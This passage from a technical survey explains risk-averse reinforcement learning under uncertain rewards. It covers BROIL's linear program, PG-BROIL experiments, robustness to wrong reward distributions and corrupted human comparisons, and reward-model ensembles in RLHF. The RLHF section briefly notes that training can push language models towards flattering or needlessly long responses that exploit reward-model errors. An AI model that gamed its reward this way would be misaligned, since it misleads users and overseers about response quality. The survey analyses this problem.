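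A bound on CVaR regret limits how much worse the agent's policies are in total than the optimal policy. It allows early policies to be as bad as the problem permits and doesn't prevent any particular disaster. Wang, Kallus and Sun's description of low CVaR regret as guaranteeing safe exploration is therefore true only in a limited sense. Keramati and colleagues more carefully distinguish learning a cautious policy quickly from avoiding harm while learning, and leave open whether one algorithm can do both. They recommend their method for settings where bad outcomes are undesirable but not catastrophic.

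A Bayes-adaptive agent can weigh the losses from exploring against the possible later gains within a single objective, because both are part of the return it evaluates. It tries an unfamiliar action only if the gains justify the risk at its level of α. It has less reason to experiment when few decisions remain. But its caution depends on how good its prior is. If the prior gives no probability to a dangerous model, the agent can't guard against that danger, however small α is.

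## Unknown rewards: from a linear program to policy gradients

When the reward function is uncertain, an agent can give each plausible reward function a probability and apply the risk measure across them. Exact planning is easier for this kind of risk than for the risk of a bad episode.

### Where the distribution over rewards comes from

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward function a designer writes as evidence about the true one. In the main example, a designer tests a robot on grass and dirt, and rewards it for reaching a target quickly and keeping off the grass. The robot later encounters lava, which the written reward doesn't penalize, so a robot that takes the reward literally drives straight through it.

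The inference assumes that the written reward leads to good behaviour in the environment the designer had in mind. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps on each type of ground, with unknown weights w. Let φ be the average feature totals of a robot that follows the written reward in the training environment. The probability that a designer with true weights w writes this reward is proportional to exp(c × w·φ), where c is the designer's assumed skill. Bayes' rule turns this into a distribution over w.

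The training environment has no lava, so the lava entry of φ is zero for every reward the designer might have written. The evidence therefore narrows down the grass weight but not the lava weight. The exact calculation requires solving a planning problem for each reward function the designer could have written. To approximate it with less computation, the robot can infer the reward as if it had watched c demonstrations with feature totals φ.

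Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning uses real demonstrations to sample reward functions, favouring those under which the demonstrated actions have high optimal Q-values. Human preferences between pairs of demonstrations can also serve as evidence about the reward.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) combines several reward functions, each written for a different environment, into a distribution over reward functions and plans with the mean. The mean is enough for a risk-neutral agent, because a policy's average return across the reward functions equals its return under their mean. A risk-averse agent also needs to know how the policy's return varies across them.

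### Planning for the worst reward function

The cautious agents of this period mostly planned for the worst plausible reward function. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to do so, including taking the worst case separately in each state or once for the whole trajectory. Taking it in each state can be more pessimistic. If a path crosses two strips of unfamiliar ground, and exactly one of them has a reward of −10 while the other has a reward of 0, the worst case for the whole trajectory is −10, but taking the worst case in each state gives −20.

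Another option is to compare each state's reward with that of some reference features. A reference is useful because we can infer a reward function from behaviour only up to a constant. Adding 5 to the return of every trajectory doesn't change which trajectory is best, but it could change which reward function looks worst.

Worst-case planning also ignores how likely each reward function is. Linear Programming Apprenticeship Learning (LPAL), which Syed and colleagues introduced in 2008, guards against the reward function under which the agent does worst relative to the demonstrator, even if the demonstrations contradict that function. The original version requires the user to know which features are good and which are bad. If the user does not know this, the worst-case reward function can penalise any departure from the demonstrator's feature totals, in either direction, so the safest policy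 is to reproduce those totals exactly.

### BROIL: the mean and the tail in one linear program

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, proposed a compromise between the mean and the worst case, known as BROIL. Suppose the agent has N reward hypotheses r₁ to r_N with probabilities p₁ to p_N. For a given policy, let v_i be its average discounted return under hypothesis i. BROIL chooses the policy that maximises

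λ · (mean of the v_i) + (1 − λ) · (CVaR of the v_i at level α),

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. With λ = 1 the agent ignores risk, and with λ = 0 it considers only the worst fraction α of hypotheses.

To solve this exactly, Brown and his co-authors describe a policy by how often it does things. Let u(s,a) be the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. Visits to a state must equal the starts there plus the arrivals from elsewhere:

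Σ_a u(s′,a) = p₀(s′) + γ · Σ_{s,a} P(s′|s,a) · u(s,a), for every state s′,

where p₀ gives the starting probabilities. Any non-negative u that meets these conditions belongs to some policy. The return under hypothesis i is v_i = Σ r_i(s,a) · u(s,a), which is linear in u. Adding the threshold formula for CVaR, with a threshold σ and shortfalls z_i, gives the full problem:

maximise λ · Σ p_i v_i + (1 − λ) · [σ − (1/α) · Σ p_i z_i]

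subject to the visit conditions, z_i ≥ σ − v_i, z_i ≥ 0 and u(s,a) ≥ 0.

The objective and all the constraints are linear, so a standard solver finds the best policy in polynomial time. The policy takes action a in state s with probability u(s,a) divided by the sum of u over all actions in s. The standard-form version in the paper's appendix has a plus sign in front of the shortfall term, which would leave the objective with no upper limit if implemented as written.

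The first section's gamble with an uncertain loss had a mean of 17 if the loss was 10 and 8 if the loss was 100. If these two hypotheses are equally likely and α = 0.5, the gamble's score is 12.5λ + 8(1 − λ), so the agent prefers it to a sure 10 when λ is above about 0.44.

### Why the agent needs no memory

To optimize the static CVaR of the return, an agent must track its total reward so far, because early rewards affect whether a later loss puts the episode in the tail. BROIL doesn't need this running total. It first averages the return over episodes under each reward hypothesis, so each v_i is a single number for the whole policy, and the tail consists of hypotheses instead of episodes. The reward collected so far in an episode is not evidence about which hypothesis is true.

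For any policy that uses the full history, there is a policy that looks only at the current state and produces the same visit counts u. The two policies then have the same return under every hypothesis, and therefore the same score. This argument assumes that the agent does not observe its rewards while it acts. If it did, one step on the unfamiliar ground might reveal the true reward there, and remembering it would be useful.

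The drawback of this simplicity is that BROIL ignores aleatoric risk. If the gamble's loss is known to be 30, the gamble scores 15 at every α and λ, and the agent always takes it over the sure 10. An agent maximising the static CVaR of its return would refuse the gamble for any α below one half.

Randomising can help here, though it could not in the exact CVaR method. Suppose action A is worth 10 under one hypothesis and 0 under the other, and action B is worth the reverse. At α = 0.5 and λ = 0, each action alone scores 0, while choosing between them with a fair coin scores 5. The agent may still get 0 in any one episode, so randomising is most useful to a designer who will run the policy many times.

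The linear program also handles unknowns that partly cancel across states. In the previous section's problem with two independent projects, scoring each state separately missed the best policy, which had a CVaR of 2.5. The program finds that policy when given the four possible combinations of payoffs as hypotheses, because a policy's visit counts don't depend on the reward function. If the transitions were uncertain too, each model would have its own visit counts, and the conditions tying them to one policy would no longer be linear. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) applies a CVaR policy gradient to uncertain transitions instead.

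### The scale of a reward function

Comparing returns across hypotheses is difficult because the scale of each reward function is uncertain, a problem that does not arise with one known reward function. Multiplying a reward function by ten leaves its best policy unchanged, so behaviour provides little information about its scale. But the scale affects which hypotheses fall in the tail. Suppose plans A and B return 1 and 3 under the first hypothesis, and 4 and 2 under the second. Plan B has the better worst case, 2 against 1. If we multiply rewards under the first hypothesis by ten, the plans return 10 and 30 there, and plan A has the better worst case, 4 against 2, although B is still better under the first hypothesis and A under the second.

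Brown and his co-authors set the length of every weight vector to 1, a convention that the demonstrations don't support. They also offer a second version of the objective, baseline regret, which replaces v_i with the policy's return minus the demonstrator's return, both under the same hypothesis. This removes any constant that all trajectories share but leaves the scale arbitrary.

Baseline regret also makes departing from the demonstrator risky. If the agent and the demonstrator spend equal time on a type of ground, its unknown weight cancels and adds no risk. The agent can still do better than the demonstrator on features whose weights have little uncertainty.

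### What the linear program achieved

The first test was a machine replacement problem with four states of wear. The cost of doing nothing was low on average but had a long tail that grew as the machine aged. With 2,000 sampled reward functions and α = 0.01, the risk-neutral policy never replaced parts. The most cautious policy always replaced them in the oldest state and sometimes in the two middle ones. Intermediate values of λ improved CVaR substantially while lowering the mean only slightly.

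In the second test, Brown and colleagues gave the agent one demonstration in a grid of white and red cells. The demonstrator stayed on white cells, but the demonstration didn't show how bad red cells were or what to do in a corner the demonstrator never visited. At λ = 0, the baseline-regret policy avoided all red cells. The version without a baseline took a shortcut through one red cell, because white cells might also carry a penalty and a longer route crosses more of them. Both policies beat LPAL and a risk-neutral method, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, when scored across the sampled reward functions.

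That comparison favours BROIL because BROIL optimises the same distribution used to score the methods. The LPAL baseline was also a version without known feature signs, so it could at best match the demonstrator's feature totals. LPAL avoided the red cells but often took a long time to finish.

The program scales well for an exact method. A laptop solved a grid of 3,600 states in about two minutes. Brown and his co-authors compare this with Chow and colleagues' risk-level method, which took two hours on a grid of similar size. But that method addressed a different and harder problem, the risk of a bad episode, and later turned out to solve it incorrectly.

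### From visit counts to a policy gradient

The linear program needs a finite list of states and known transition probabilities. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, removed both requirements with a method called PG-BROIL. It repeats four steps:

- Run the current policy for a batch of episodes.
- Compute the return of every episode under every reward hypothesis, and average over the episodes to estimate each v_i.
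- Find the threshold σ that maximises σ − (1/α) · Σ p_i · max(σ − v_i, 0). This function is made of straight lines that meet at the values v_i, so it is enough to try each v_i.
- Take a policy-gradient step in which hypothesis i has the weight p_i · [λ + (1 − λ)/α] if v_i is at or below σ, and p_i · λ otherwise.

With λ = 1, this is an ordinary policy gradient on the mean reward function. With λ = 0, the agent improves only its performance under the hypotheses where it currently does worst. As its performance under those hypotheses improves, others may replace them in the tail.

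The second step makes the method practical. Scoring one recorded episode under 20 reward functions takes extra computation but no extra experience. The tail consists of hypotheses about the reward function, so every episode contributes to the update, whereas methods that compute gradients only from the worst episodes discard most of the batch when α is small. Unlike the linear program, which finds the best policy for its hypotheses, gradient steps on a neural network may stop at a poor one.

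### Crossing uncertain ground

One of the test problems is a navigation task in which a robot can cut across a region of uncertain cost or go around it. The region might be grass that hides mud or holes. Crossing is worth b, with these probabilities:

| Value of crossing, b | −500 | −40 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The mean is 5, so a risk-neutral robot crosses. The run used α = 0.04. For a policy that always crosses, the five candidate thresholds from −500 to 50 score −500, −615, −675, −935 and −1,075. The highest score is −500, at σ = −500, so the CVaR is −500. It would be the same at α = 0.05.

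Suppose that crossing happens once and the detour costs D, whatever the ground is like. Crossing scores 5λ − 500(1 − λ), or 505λ − 500, and the detour scores −D. The robot should therefore cross only if

λ > (500 − D)/505.

With a detour cost of 50, it crosses if λ is above about 0.89, and with a detour cost of 250, the threshold falls to about 0.50. The paper's reward formula subtracts b, although the text treats a positive b as good. Taken literally, the formula would make crossing cost 5 on average and never more than 50, with a small chance of gaining 500.

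The example also shows a small error in the gradient weights. The −500 hypothesis has a probability of 0.05, so a 4% tail contains only part of it. Its weight in the CVaR term should therefore be 1, but the rule gives it 0.05/0.04 = 1.25. With a detour cost of 50, this error would make training switch from avoiding to crossing at a λ of about 0.91 instead of 0.89. The error can be larger when a value lies exactly on the edge of the tail. At α = 0.05, for example, the thresholds −500 and −40 tie, and choosing −40 gives both hypotheses full weight.

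In the experiment, the robot cut straight across the region at high λ, partly avoided it at λ = 0.45 and almost entirely avoided it at low λ. The policy for λ = 0 had a worse mean and a worse CVaR than the policy for λ = 0.2. Javed and colleagues attribute such instability near λ = 0 to the weights jumping as hypotheses enter and leave the tail.

They also tried replacing CVaR with the entropic risk measure, whose weights change smoothly. It gives hypothesis i a weight proportional to p_i · exp(−βv_i). For a robot that crosses, with β = 0.01, the −500 hypothesis gets about 91% of the weight. The results were similar to CVaR's, except that at low λ the robot cut through the edge of the region instead of avoiding it.

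### Learning from a few preferences

Three further experiments started from human or simulated preferences between demonstrations. In TrashBot, a robot should collect trash in a white area and stay out of a gray border. The researchers supplied only three comparisons between pairs of demonstrations. In Reacher, a robot arm moves to a target and may encounter a region that no demonstration entered.

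Three of the baselines learn from demonstrations. Behavioural cloning copies the demonstrated actions. GAIL trains the agent until a classifier cannot distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrations, and RAIL adds CVaR over episodes to GAIL. The other two infer a reward function from the preferences; one optimises the most likely reward function and the other optimises the mean. The table gives averages and standard deviations over ten random seeds for TrashBot and three for Reacher.

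| Method | TrashBot: pieces collected | TrashBot: steps in gray area | Reacher: steps in uncertain region | Reacher: steps at target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3.4 ± 1.8 | 2.7 ± 6.2 | 11.3 ± 27.4 | 39.9 ± 62.3 |
| GAIL | 2.2 ± 1.5 | 3.7 ± 9.9 | 2.3 ± 1.7 | 5.1 ± 13.0 |
| RAIL | 1.1 ± 1.2 | 2.2 ± 6.9 | 2.1 ± 1.2 | 4.6 ± 27.0 |
| Most likely reward | 2.6 ± 1.5 | 1.2 ± 2.7 | 28.4 ± 37.7 | 16.8 ± 30.4 |
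| Mean reward | 1.6 ± 1.3 | 1.2 ± 1.7 | 13.5 ± 35.0 | 94.5 ± 70.1 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 ± 0.5 | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 1.7 ± 7.2 | 102.0 ± 60.5 |

The most informative comparison is with the mean-reward agent, which uses the same distribution over rewards but ignores risk. In Reacher, the result matches the theory. The preferences gave no information about the uncertain region, so its weight ranged from −1 to +1 across the hypotheses. The mean weight happened to be positive, and the mean-reward agent often entered the region. PG-BROIL stayed out and spent about as long at the target. However, the spreads are wide and the results come from only three seeds.

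The TrashBot result is larger but harder to interpret. The mean reward function gave about equal weight to being in the white area and to picking up a piece of trash, so the risk-neutral agent could earn almost as much by idling there. Javed and colleagues explain that many hypotheses gave the white area a negative weight, so a risk-averse agent could not rely on idling and had to collect trash. But new trash appears only in the white area, so staying there and collecting trash also beats idling under the mean reward. Part of PG-BROIL's advantage may therefore come from a clearer training signal rather than a different optimal policy.

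In a separate TrashBot run reported in the appendix, PG-BROIL collected 9.2 ± 2.2 pieces of trash and spent 2.0 ± 5.9 steps in the gray area. It still collected far more trash than GAIL, but avoided the gray area much less reliably than the main table suggests.

The last test was the Atari game Boxing, with three seeds and preferences over weak demonstrations. The score is the number of hits landed minus the number received. PG-BROIL averaged 23.9 ± 13.5, and the best of the five baselines averaged 1.7 ± 5.3. The most likely and mean reward functions both weighted landing hits heavily but did not account for the danger of standing close to the opponent.

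These experiments leave several doubts about wider use. The reward hypotheses were weighted sums of two or three hand-made features, so a designer had already picked out what might matter. The best λ was 0.8 for TrashBot and 0.3 for Boxing, and the Reacher run used 0.15. A designer who does not know the true reward has no obvious way to choose λ. The software also kept only 20 samples of the reward distribution, so the tail is the single worst sample at α = 0.05 and the worst two at α = 0.1. This is close to the worst-case planning that BROIL was meant to soften.

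### When the distribution itself may be wrong

BROIL assumes its distribution over reward functions is correct. *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* (Ruan, Chen and Ho, 2023) lets an adversary choose the distribution as well, from those within a fixed Wasserstein distance of the estimated one. For an agent that maximises the mean, this amounts to subtracting from the mean a penalty that grows with the norm of the vector of visit counts, which discourages the agent from concentrating its visits on a few states and actions.

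Ruan and colleagues combine the mean with VaR instead of CVaR. Optimising VaR across reward hypotheses is NP-hard in general, but Delage and Mannor showed in 2010 that it is easy when the rewards are jointly Gaussian. A policy's return across hypotheses is then Gaussian too, and its VaR is the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. For example, a policy with mean 100 and standard deviation 40 has a VaR of about 34 at α = 0.05. Ruan and colleagues start from a Gaussian or similar distribution and prove that guarding against nearby distributions has the same effect as using a smaller α.

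They report that their model did better than BROIL on the mean and on VaR at levels of 5%, 10% and 15%. BROIL optimises CVaR, so comparing the two on VaR partly measures the difference between their objectives. They argue that samples estimate VaR more reliably than CVaR when rewards have heavy tails. That is an advantage when data is limited, but VaR does not measure how bad the worst hypotheses are.

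### Corrupted human comparisons

Evidence about rewards can also be wrong because people make mistakes or deliberately mislead the agent. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (September 2026), Ni and Lai study an agent that never sees a numerical reward. After each episode, someone says whether it was better or worse than a fixed reference episode. An adversary may reverse up to C of these answers over K episodes.

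Their objective is static CVaR of the return, so the risk comes from chance within an episode, and the agent must track a budget as it acts. They treat reward uncertainty in the opposite way to BROIL, which is designed for an agent that will get no more evidence. Their agent keeps a set of reward functions consistent with its data and plans with the most favourable one, so that it collects comparisons that could prove that function wrong.

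A false answer does the most damage when it concerns a kind of episode that the agent has rarely compared. Ni and Lai therefore give such comparisons less weight, and fix the weight before the answer arrives. If the transitions are known and the reward is a weighted sum of d features, regret is at most of the order of

(d/κ) · √(K/α) + d · C/(κα),

ignoring logarithms and smaller terms. The constant κ measures how strongly people's answers respond to differences in reward. At α = 0.05, risk aversion multiplies the first term by about 4.5 but the cost of each false answer by 20, because the false answers may all concern the few episodes that make up the tail.

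They tested the method on a two-step problem with nine choices, α = 0.2 and 20 reversed answers in 6,000 episodes. Across four kinds of attack, its average total regret was between 2,603 and 2,700, compared with 5,367 to 5,505 for a version that weighted all comparisons equally. A third method, which did not allow for false answers, sometimes had lower regret than both. However, once there were 80 false answers, its set of plausible reward functions excluded the true one in every trial. The guarantee requires an upper limit on C in advance and an exact planner. In the experiment, the planner enumerated all the policies.

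### Uncertain reward models for language models

Reward uncertainty now matters most in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train language models. People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The language model then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. This training can push the language model towards responses that the reward model overrates, such as flattering or needlessly long ones.

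Risk aversion can enter this process in different places. Chaudhary and colleagues (2024) trust a single reward model and apply CVaR to the responses. According to *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), their objective takes the mean reward of the worst fraction α of responses to each prompt, then averages over prompts. This makes responses that the reward model scores poorly rarer, but it doesn't protect against errors in the reward model.

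Other methods apply caution to the disagreement between several reward models. Coste and colleagues (2024) score each response by the average of the models, by the lowest score, or by the average minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that all three are special cases or approximations of the entropic risk measure. If an adversary may distort the distribution of a response's reward R, at a cost of τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the response is worth

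−τ · log E[exp(−R/τ)].

This is ERM with β = 1/τ. The formula approaches the average score as τ grows and the lowest score as τ nears zero. For Gaussian rewards, it is exactly the average minus 1/(2τ) times the variance.

The Gaussian version can be very inaccurate when a few models give a response much lower scores than the rest. Suppose eight of ten models give a response a score of 2 and the other two give −2. The average is 1.2 and the variance is 2.56. At τ = 1, the exact formula gives −0.46 and the Gaussian one gives −0.08. At τ = 0.2, they give −1.7 and −5.2, and −5.2 is far below any score in the ensemble. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the Gaussian version for small ensembles, because a few models reveal little about the distribution's shape beyond its mean and variance. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71% with five models.

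They suggest setting τ equal to the coefficient that already penalises the language model for moving away from its original behaviour. This leaves one less number to tune, but they acknowledge that the two coefficients control different things. The paper contains no experiments that test the choice.

Unlike BROIL, these rules apply the risk measure to each response before averaging over responses. Suppose two reward models score response A at 10 and 0, response B at 0 and 10, and response C at 4 and 4. Taking the lower score for each response favours C, which is worth 4. BROIL with α = 0.5 and λ = 0 would alternate between A and B, since each reward model would then give an average of 5. This hedge looks unwise for a language model. A response that scores high under one reward model and low under the other may exploit an error, and a user who receives it does not benefit from errors cancelling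 across other responses.

Recent work has focused on estimating the reward distribution better. Sun and colleagues (2025) train a reward model that outputs a distribution of rewards for each response to a prompt, and penalise the language model for uncertainty. Yang and colleagues (2026) apply Bayesian inference to the last layer of a single reward model, which gives a Gaussian distribution without training an ensemble. These distributions help only if they are wide where the reward model is wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) found that ensemble members can make the same errors, and when every model overrates a response, there is no disagreement for a risk measure to penalise.
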